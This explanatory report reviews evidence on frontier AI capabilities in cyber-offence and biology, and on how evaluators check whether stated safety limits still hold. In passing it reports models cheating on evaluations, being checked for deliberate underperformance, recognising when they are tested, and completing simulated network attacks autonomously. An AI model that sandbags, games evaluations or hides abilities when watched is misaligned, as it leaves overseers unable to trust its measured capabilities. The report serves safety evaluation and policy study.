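The sceptics' comparison had two problems. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, but companies received a much stronger version in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem in April, when no public test of exploit development was hard enough for the model.

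Some of the index's data come from Anthropic's own reports, and one of its benchmarks is Anthropic's, so it is not fully independent of the company. The index also shows a less abrupt advance than the Firefox figures do. If the earlier trend had continued, models would still have reached this level around November 2026. An exploit works only if every part of it works, so a moderate gain in skill can turn a model that almost always fails into one that often succeeds.

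Progress in finding vulnerabilities was harder to judge, because no unsaturated benchmark measured it. Twenty-one notable organisations that had been using the model reported 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 average in April and 262% more in May. Epoch AI warned that spending could explain much of the increase. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had spent as much on them.

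The Firefox figures have a similar weakness. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the browser, compared with 22 in earlier testing with Claude Opus. Fourteen of the 22 were high severity, but nobody had disclosed the severity of the 271. Without that, and without knowing how much effort went into each search, readers cannot tell how much better the new model was.

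The strongest dissent came from the lead maintainer of curl, widely used and heavily checked software for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl and reported four others that were not real. The maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than earlier AI tools had.

Epoch AI took this as a sign that earlier tools were already very good at finding flaws. This is plausible because several had already searched curl. But curl may also have had few flaws left to find, so the result is weak evidence about less carefully checked software, which is most of what attackers encounter. The result also doesn't conflict with the evidence on exploits, because the maintainer was talking about finding problems.

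IAPS, relying on Anthropic's assessments, had described the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as the model's most significant advance. Epoch AI's account is better supported, because Epoch AI considered how much companies had spent and drew on several benchmarks for exploit development. Its account suggests that, in discovery, the model mainly got better at judging which flaws were serious and raised fewer false alarms. These improvements can still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report before anyone fixes the flaw.

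### From simulated attacks to real ones

Attackers need an exploit, but they also have to find a way into a network and move through it to reach their target. The UK AI Security Institute tests the whole sequence on its simulated company network, where models had shown much more ability when given a larger token budget. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. IAPS reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the entire attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security by itself.

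At first, no model could complete the institute's simulation of an industrial control system. By June, Epoch AI was reporting that the April version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. On 1 December, the NCSC published the blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest simulation the institute had built, which contained no deliberately planted flaw.

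These results remove much of the reason for thinking fully automated advanced attacks unlikely, because the technical obstacles now look much smaller. They do not yet refute the 2025 forecast about such attacks, because the forecast concerned what attackers would do, the period it covers is not over, and a simulation is not the same as a well-defended organisation. The NCSC's own warnings have become more urgent. In November 2026 it advised Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

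Evidence of harm has appeared more slowly than evidence of ability. In early November, the NCSC's chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. Developers were fixing far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks that used them, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

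Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin (2026) adds, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new abilities. The attackers used cheap open models, or illegally resold access, with software originally made for testing defences. AI let them work faster, at lower cost and against more targets. So even a correct finding that models could not discover new kinds of weakness would have done little to protect organisations that had left old ones unfixed.

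## Biology

A common fear about language models is that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The risk depends on the person as well as the model, so researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without one. Experts have both underestimated and overestimated models. Most expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a difficult test until after 2030, but one had by April 2025. Forecasters expected models to help novices a good deal in a real laboratory that summer, but a trial with 153 people found no clear benefit.

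### Better than a search engine?

In 2023, Soice and colleagues asked small groups of students with no scientific training to plan a biological attack with the help of chatbots, including GPT-4. They concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible". In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a 2024 review of the evidence, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the students would have found just as much with a search engine.

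In 2024, RAND, a policy research organisation, tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack. It randomly assigned 45 people, working in teams, to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, then scored each team's plan. The teams with a model did not score significantly higher. RAND did not name the models, but they were public versions that sometimes refused to help, so the test may have understated what they could do. RAND called its findings exploratory and did not rule out that more capable models would make a difference.

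OpenAI ran a larger test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 undergraduates, using a version that refused fewer requests. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but this does not show that the model made no difference, because in such small groups only a large effect would have reached significance.

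In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, said that "at this time" language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon. That qualifier limited the claim to the models of early 2024, although the commission didn't name any of them. Its reason, that models provide no information beyond what is already on the internet, was weaker, because information can be useful without being new. Someone who has read every relevant page may still not know which one explains why an experiment failed, and a model that picked out the right explanation would help them.

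Peppin and colleagues similarly concluded in December 2024 that popular concerns about AI and biological risk lacked scientific support, after reviewing the studies by Soice, RAND and OpenAI, along with Anthropic's brief report of "minor uplift" from Claude 3. They said that their findings offered no conclusions about future models and that it would be "irresponsible" to dismiss the possibility of harm. Their position was far more careful than the University of Bath's announcement four months earlier, which made a claim about language models in general.

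Peppin and colleagues wrote about "current" models three months after o1 was released, but the studies that compared a model with the internet had used GPT-4, Claude 3 or, in RAND's case, unnamed models. The review does discuss o1, which OpenAI had reported could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That went beyond anything the earlier studies had found. A reader who took "current" to include o1 would have been relying on results from weaker models.

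Peppin and colleagues had another reason for doubt that applied to any model. Gathering information is only an early step in making a weapon. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and no study had tested whether help with planning made the later stages more likely to succeed. This became the main argument that even a very knowledgeable model would be of little use to a novice.

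### Tacit knowledge

OpenAI relied on this argument when it released o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini. According to Peppin and colleagues, it rated the risk as limited because a biological threat requires "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". Such skills are a form of tacit knowledge, which people gain by experience and find difficult to write down or teach. The safety claim has this form:

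1. Making a dangerous virus takes skills that people can learn only by practice.
2. A language model can explain things to a novice but cannot give them practice.
3. So a language model cannot enable a novice to make a dangerous virus.

This argument depends mainly on a limit of the user, unlike the arguments from planning or arithmetic. If it is sound, it could hold for much better models too, so a mistake in it would also take a long time to notice.

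Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argue that the first premise is wrong and that safety assessments have therefore underestimated the danger. They point to people without formal training who completed difficult technical projects, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. They also review attempts to document how scientists construct viruses and conclude that text can convey much more of the work than the assessments assumed.

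Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that all three gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus. In the edition RAND published in December 2025, they conclude that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The conversations are good evidence that these models had the relevant knowledge, but much weaker evidence about what novices could do with it. Brent is a molecular biologist who knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, and nobody tested in a laboratory whether a beginner could follow the instructions. In the Norwegian case, one determined amateur succeeded at a chemical task, but this doesn't show how many others tried and failed, or that biological work is equally tolerant of mistakes.

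Part of the disagreement comes from using the term "tacit knowledge" for very different skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 2026) describes three kinds. Some tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Some is physical, like muscle memory. The rest belongs to a group whose members each know a different part of the work.

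Jia and colleagues think it is more useful to ask how long a skill takes to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with a supervisor, or weeks without one. Learning to follow a long set of instructions reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year.

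These figures show that basic skills are common. But most of those students learned with a teacher, a working laboratory and classmates to ask, so the figures are weak evidence of how well someone working alone would do. To test that, researchers had to put novices in a laboratory without a teacher.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Two nonprofits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tested the models' own knowledge of practical problems before anyone had done so on a large scale. The questions in their Virology Capabilities Test cover why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong or what to do about it, and some include images. Each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Even with only four statements, a random guess would be right about one time in 16.

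Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists when compared with each one on questions from that person's field. The questions tested troubleshooting, which depends heavily on expert judgement that people seldom write down, so the result also weakens the idea that models cannot acquire tacit knowledge. At least some of that knowledge was evidently in the training data or could be inferred from it.

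A language model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test years before specialists expected it. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. They asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various abilities of language models, including this one, would change that likelihood.

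The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top team of virologists on the test, which the median expert did not expect until after 2030. SecureBio then gave the test to teams of virologists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

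The experts reached their 1.5% estimate by imagining a model with this ability and guessing what else would be true of the world at the time. Some probably thought that such a model could also coach a novice at the bench. If so, they were using the test score as a sign of a broader ability. A model could reach that score without having the broader ability, so the true risk had not necessarily become 1.5%.

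The survey respondents may have had trouble with these conditions. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly less than the 1.5% for a high test score, although helping millions of people make a live virus would surely be more alarming. Such a small gap may be noise, but it suggests that the estimates are too rough to support fine comparisons.

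The experts were more confident about precautions. They thought the risk in the influenza scenario would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Both measures would take time to introduce, and a forecast that put the danger after 2030 gave governments a reason to wait.

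### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest test of how much language models help novices with laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use the internet plus the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3. Earlier studies of this kind had involved ten people or fewer.

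The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Active Site treated three of the tasks as the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. For safety, the trial used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions for the tasks and nobody to ask. The scientists who judged their work did not know which participants had used a model.

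The developers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions, so the filters can't explain a poor result. Everyone also had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment.

Only nine people finished all three core tasks. Four of them had used models (5.2% of that group) and five had not (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

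| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Few people had expected this result. Before it was known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give these median forecasts for the share of participants who would finish the core tasks.

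| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they overestimated what beginners could do without AI. Their median forecasts imply that a model would make success about a third more likely. The superforecasters' medians were closer to the actual rates, and imply that a model would double the chance of success. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, but the ranking is the reverse of that in mathematics, where the experts did better.

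### What nine successes can show

The numbers are far too small to prove that the models were useless or a slight hindrance. If one more person with a model had succeeded and one fewer person without, the success rates would have been 6.5% with a model and 5.3% without.

Hong and colleagues estimate that people with access to language models were 0.79 times as likely to finish the core tasks as people without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the chance of success to roughly a quarter or more than doubling it.

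Active Site planned the trial's size around expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason to give it less weight than the analysis they had planned. Even so, the estimate makes a very large effect on these tasks unlikely.

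The secondary results mostly favour the models. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Their higher success rate on this task just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on all of them except the last step in assembling DNA.

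None of these findings is strong on its own, since researchers who make many comparisons will usually find a few that look impressive by chance. But the findings point in the same direction, and the individual steps provide more information than the final outcome because many more people reached them. The best reading is that models from mid-2025 helped novices a little, mainly to get started, and that the trial could not show whether this made them more likely to finish.

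More than half the people with no model and no teacher managed to grow cells within eight weeks. This is also some evidence against the argument from tacit knowledge, because specialists had assumed that the clean technique and trained eye needed to grow cells would be hard to learn without a mentor.

### Why a high score did not become help

In the summer of 2025, the same models that outscored virologists on a test made no clear difference to beginners in a laboratory. One reason is that experts write the test questions, describing the problem in technical terms and including the details that matter, so a model only has to answer. A beginner may not notice the important detail, ask about the wrong thing, or accept an answer that an expert would reject.

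Participants' use of the models over the eight weeks also ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a great deal in working out what has gone wrong. These users seem to have under-elicited the models. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. If poor elicitation was the problem, more of the same kind of use would not have fixed it.

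Text may also be a poor way to teach physical work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. During the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

A later analysis found a simpler cause for many failures, which was bad advice from the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND examined participants' conversations and lab notebooks. They focused on the DNA task, in which participants first have to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a suitable way to join them. People can make this choice entirely at a computer.

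Of the 60 people who had models and requested materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked. The notebooks showed that 27 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials, but many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right. Only 12 of them succeeded, which made it seem in that analysis that most had failed at the physical work. The 12 successes are 21% of the 56, but 41% of the 29 who had a workable plan.

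The 41% may overestimate how well most beginners would do with the right plan, because people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Wrong advice isn't the whole explanation either, since people without models had to make the same choice and about as many of them completed the task. The analysis does show that a large share of the failures came before any manual skill was involved. Those failures were therefore weak evidence that tacit knowledge is a barrier, and better models could prevent them.

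Rodriguez and colleagues say that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They predict that future trials will find more uplift. That is plausible, but a participant who gets correct advice can still fail in all the other ways that participants did in 2025.

### Novices at a computer

If physical work and poor questions were holding novices back, models should help much more with tasks that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight sets of questions and projects relevant to biosecurity, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Some projects allowed up to 13 hours, and participants in the AI group could compare answers from several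 models.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts working without AI were available for four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were largely of the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so the difference between the two studies' results probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models.

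The models alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Some participants must have rejected correct answers or asked in ways that led to worse ones. This supports the idea that users don't get a model's best answers, but it makes the fourfold gain less surprising. A novice can do well on a written test by copying the model's answer, which isn't possible in laboratory work.

The study has weaknesses. Ten participants did all the multiple-choice and short written tasks, the participants knew which group they were in, and a few found questions from two of the tests online. These problems could change the size of the effect but are unlikely to account for all of it. Most participants (89.6%) also reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information from the models despite their safeguards.

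Experts may also gain from models, and they have fewer of the novices' problems. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but the graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The difference was statistically significant, unlike in RAND's study two years earlier, which also tested planning on paper. The early studies are now outdated evidence for the claim that models add nothing to an internet search.

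### Judgement and machines

Newer tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each agent what experiment to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one.

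The low scores are some evidence that expert judgement was still a weakness for the agents in September 2026. But one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed, so the scores partly reflect what they failed to consider unprompted. The criteria also follow the laboratory's own decisions, so an agent could lose points for proposing a different but sensible experiment. Each agent had only one attempt per task.

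The images in a test can also make laboratory work look easier than it is. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks use charts and pictures that scientists selected for publication. Ordinary work produces blurred images, failed experiments and contradictory results. The paper's new benchmark has 100 routine tasks based on raw data of this kind, which should make it a better guide to whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

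Automation could also weaken the argument from tacit knowledge, because a user needs much less skill if a machine does the physical work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a written request into an experiment and direct the equipment that carries it out. The equipment extends what a model can do, as a calculator would, so a claim about what a novice can do with a chatbot does not cover this kind of laboratory.

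AutoDNA is still far from letting a novice do anything dangerous. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its materials, dealt with equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations used only DNA and related molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the researchers did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work. Developers have started to examine this possibility. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Turner reports that OpenAI's latest safety tests include one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself.

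### How much the trial should change anyone's mind

The forecasters who had overestimated the models changed their views only a little when they learned the trial's results. Parry and colleagues asked them about the chance that a human-caused outbreak, whether accidental or deliberate, would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

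Forecasters in this survey gave 0.3% even though o3 had already matched the top team of virologists, the event that had led the earlier group of experts to raise their estimate to 1.5%. The two surveys asked different people and defined the outbreak differently, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. But it seems that a model actually passing the test alarmed forecasters much less than the earlier group had imagined.

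The forecasters said their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without. They did not think this result likely, and expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These figures may well be too low, because forecasters have often underestimated progress in AI and wrong advice caused many of the 2025 failures.

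The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and all the materials, simplified the DNA task, and used a virus that is generally simpler to make than influenza. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions, and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the most harm the best models could do. They also put "Mid-2025" in their title, so readers can tell from the title alone which models the finding is about.

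That date matters because trials are slow. In a 2026 article for METR, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. When the results came out in February 2026, the models tested were at least six months old.

When models scored below experts on biology tests, companies could treat that as evidence that the models would not help an attacker much. Models now outscore experts on most of these tests, so the tests no longer provide that evidence, and the trial shows that a high score does not prove danger either. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year to check what scores on these quicker tests mean, and continuing to use the tests on each new model in between.

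A more helpful model might then be in use for months before anyone had measured its effect. Righetti thinks that may be tolerable for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can still tighten the safeguards. It is much harder to accept for a model that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. Effective safeguards can also take months to build, so Righetti argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows they are needed.

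## Checking whether a stated limit still holds

Laboratory trials with novices take so long that the models tested are already old when the results appear. AI companies and outside evaluators therefore need quicker ways to check whether a limit still holds. They rerun old tests on new models, look for abilities that a test might have missed, replace tests that have become too easy, and decide in advance when a result expires.

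### Rerunning an old failure

The simplest check is to give a new model a task on which an older one did badly. Anthropic gives each model it releases the same optimisation task and measures the speed-up the model achieves. Winsome Marketing, drawing on Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview a 52-fold one by April 2026. A skilled researcher achieves about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours. Claude therefore fell short of a skilled researcher on this task in May 2025 but was far ahead within a year.

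A speed-up has no fixed maximum, so this task stays informative for longer than a test scored out of 100. But it covers only a narrow part of research. Anthropic says its employees progress from carrying out tasks others have specified, to working out how to reach a goal, to deciding which problems are worth working on. In the optimisation task, the model is given the goal, so even a huge speed-up doesn't show that it can choose a good research problem.

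Rerunning the original test can also mislead. If the questions and answers are public, a new model may have learned them in training. An exact repeat also carries over any failure of the original test to bring out a model's full ability.

### Elicitation and safety margins

Giving a model tools, room to reason and repeated attempts, as Project Zero did, removes handicaps that testers impose by accident, but it doesn't help if the model does badly on purpose. METR checked for deliberate underperformance when it tested GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning helped establish that the model was probably not doing this. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is.

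METR also asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. These checks depend on the model's written reasoning reflecting what it is really doing and on the company answering accurately. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

Even careful testers will miss something, so they need a margin between what they measured and the level they consider dangerous. How long the margin lasts depends on how fast models improve. Suppose that a model's time horizon is *H*, that a harm becomes plausible at a horizon of *T*, and that horizons double every *D* months. New models should then reach the dangerous level after about

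*D* × log₂(*T* / *H*) months.

If *T* is four times *H*, the horizon must double twice to reach *T*. That would take 14 months at the pace of 2019 to early 2025, when horizons doubled every seven months, but about seven months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. If poor elicitation also hid half of the model's true horizon, only one doubling remains, which would take less than four months at the recent pace.

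Elicitation errors can easily be large enough to matter, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it raised the token limit on its simulated networks. The formula also relies on steady improvement, but some abilities appear more suddenly, as exploit-building did with Mythos Preview.

### Replacing tests that models have outgrown

Margins and reruns both require a test that models can still fail. For AI research and development (R&D), such tests are running out. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". METR's new, longer tasks only partly solve the problem, because most of their human completion times are estimates.

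*wunan's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, discusses an Anthropic system card in which all the AI R&D tests were close to saturation. Anthropic also asked heavy users on its staff, whose median answer was that the model made them about twice as productive. One commenter did not believe the figure, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk from automated R&D to be low, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of the company's entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence from internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

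METR (2026) did not think this evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Its review, published in May, criticised the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and how it framed them. METR also objected that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate the work. That objection would stand even if the survey had been perfect, because it challenges the second premise of the inability argument, that the harm requires the missing ability.

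When a later survey suggested that Mythos Preview had made Anthropic employees four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called for the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. It also called for Anthropic to state its own view precisely and explain its reasons, even if it had to redact some of the evidence.

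Employees' productivity should be distinguished from the pace of AI progress, because the first can rise much more than the second. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better methods. In this model, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so making researchers four times as productive only doubles its pace. Overall progress speeds up by less than that, possibly much less, because models also improve through larger training runs, which the extra labour does not accelerate.

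Evaluators can also track an index that combines many benchmarks, as Anthropic does with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can add harder tests to an index as old ones saturate, so it can outlast any single benchmark. However, how they choose to place easy and hard tests on one scale can greatly change the result.

### When a result expires

A result can expire on a set date or once models have improved by a set amount, and Anthropic has used both rules. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The 2025 version of its safety policy also required a full new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computing power.

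Some safety arguments define in advance which later models they cover. In a 2025 pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this conclusion to future models only within a specified scope. Setting the scope in advance saves work when a new model barely differs from the last one, but it requires a reliable measure of that difference, which saturated tests can't provide.

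A date is easier to enforce, but models can change a lot before it arrives. At the recent pace, time horizons roughly triple in six months. But regular renewal catches old mistakes as well as new abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, says the company raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests) that it had overlooked for eleven months.

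### Two editions of the International AI Safety Report

Official summaries of the evidence have the same problem. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* stated that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful robotic work such as household tasks, carry out long projects such as several days of programming or research by itself, or consistently avoid false statements. The report also described a broad consensus that current AI lacked the abilities needed to escape human control.

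Writing on the International AI Safety Report ended in early December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced o3, which did so much better than earlier models on difficult reasoning tests that Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, added a note about the results before publication.

The 2026 edition, published in February, was more specific about long tasks. Citing METR's measurements at an 80% success rate, it said that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It did not claim that AI could manage projects lasting several days, and it noted that models still had trouble recovering from basic errors during long tasks. It still judged that current systems could not escape human control, but added that they were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

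The largest change concerned biological weapons. The 2025 edition had already reported that models could write better technical plans than experts with doctorates, but stressed that the practical effect was uncertain. The next year's edition cited o3's virology score and several companies that had added safeguards because they could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The score was evidence that models had a relevant ability, while the companies' decisions showed only that they no longer had good evidence that models lacked it. That weaker finding is still enough to undermine a safety claim that depends on models lacking the ability.

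The 2026 edition also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. This is a reason to doubt low scores in general, including those behind the limits the edition kept.

Such figures change too quickly for a yearly report to keep up, so Bengio's team also published two shorter updates in late 2025. Even so, the half-hour figure was out of date two months after it appeared, when METR's 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026.

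### Anthropic's threshold

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how hard it can be to establish a limit, even with access to a company's internal data. The speedup matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and build protections before a more capable one arrives.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic's policy sets out two ways its threshold for automated R&D can be met. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings the improvement that would previously have taken two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. This second route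 applies as soon as Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling.

In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software. In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

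METR, which had read both versions, calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

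The public statement was therefore probably true but still misleading. A reader who learns that research is "not yet" twice as fast might imagine a factor of 1.3, well below two. They would have known there was no margin left if the statement had said "about two, and possibly more."

The same day, METR published a broader study of Anthropic's pace, based on 11 weeks of work that included interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not ask to use the company's unreleased models, so it relied on records and what staff told it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) gives estimates of how fast models were improving on well-specified tasks, compared with the period before October 2025.

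| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
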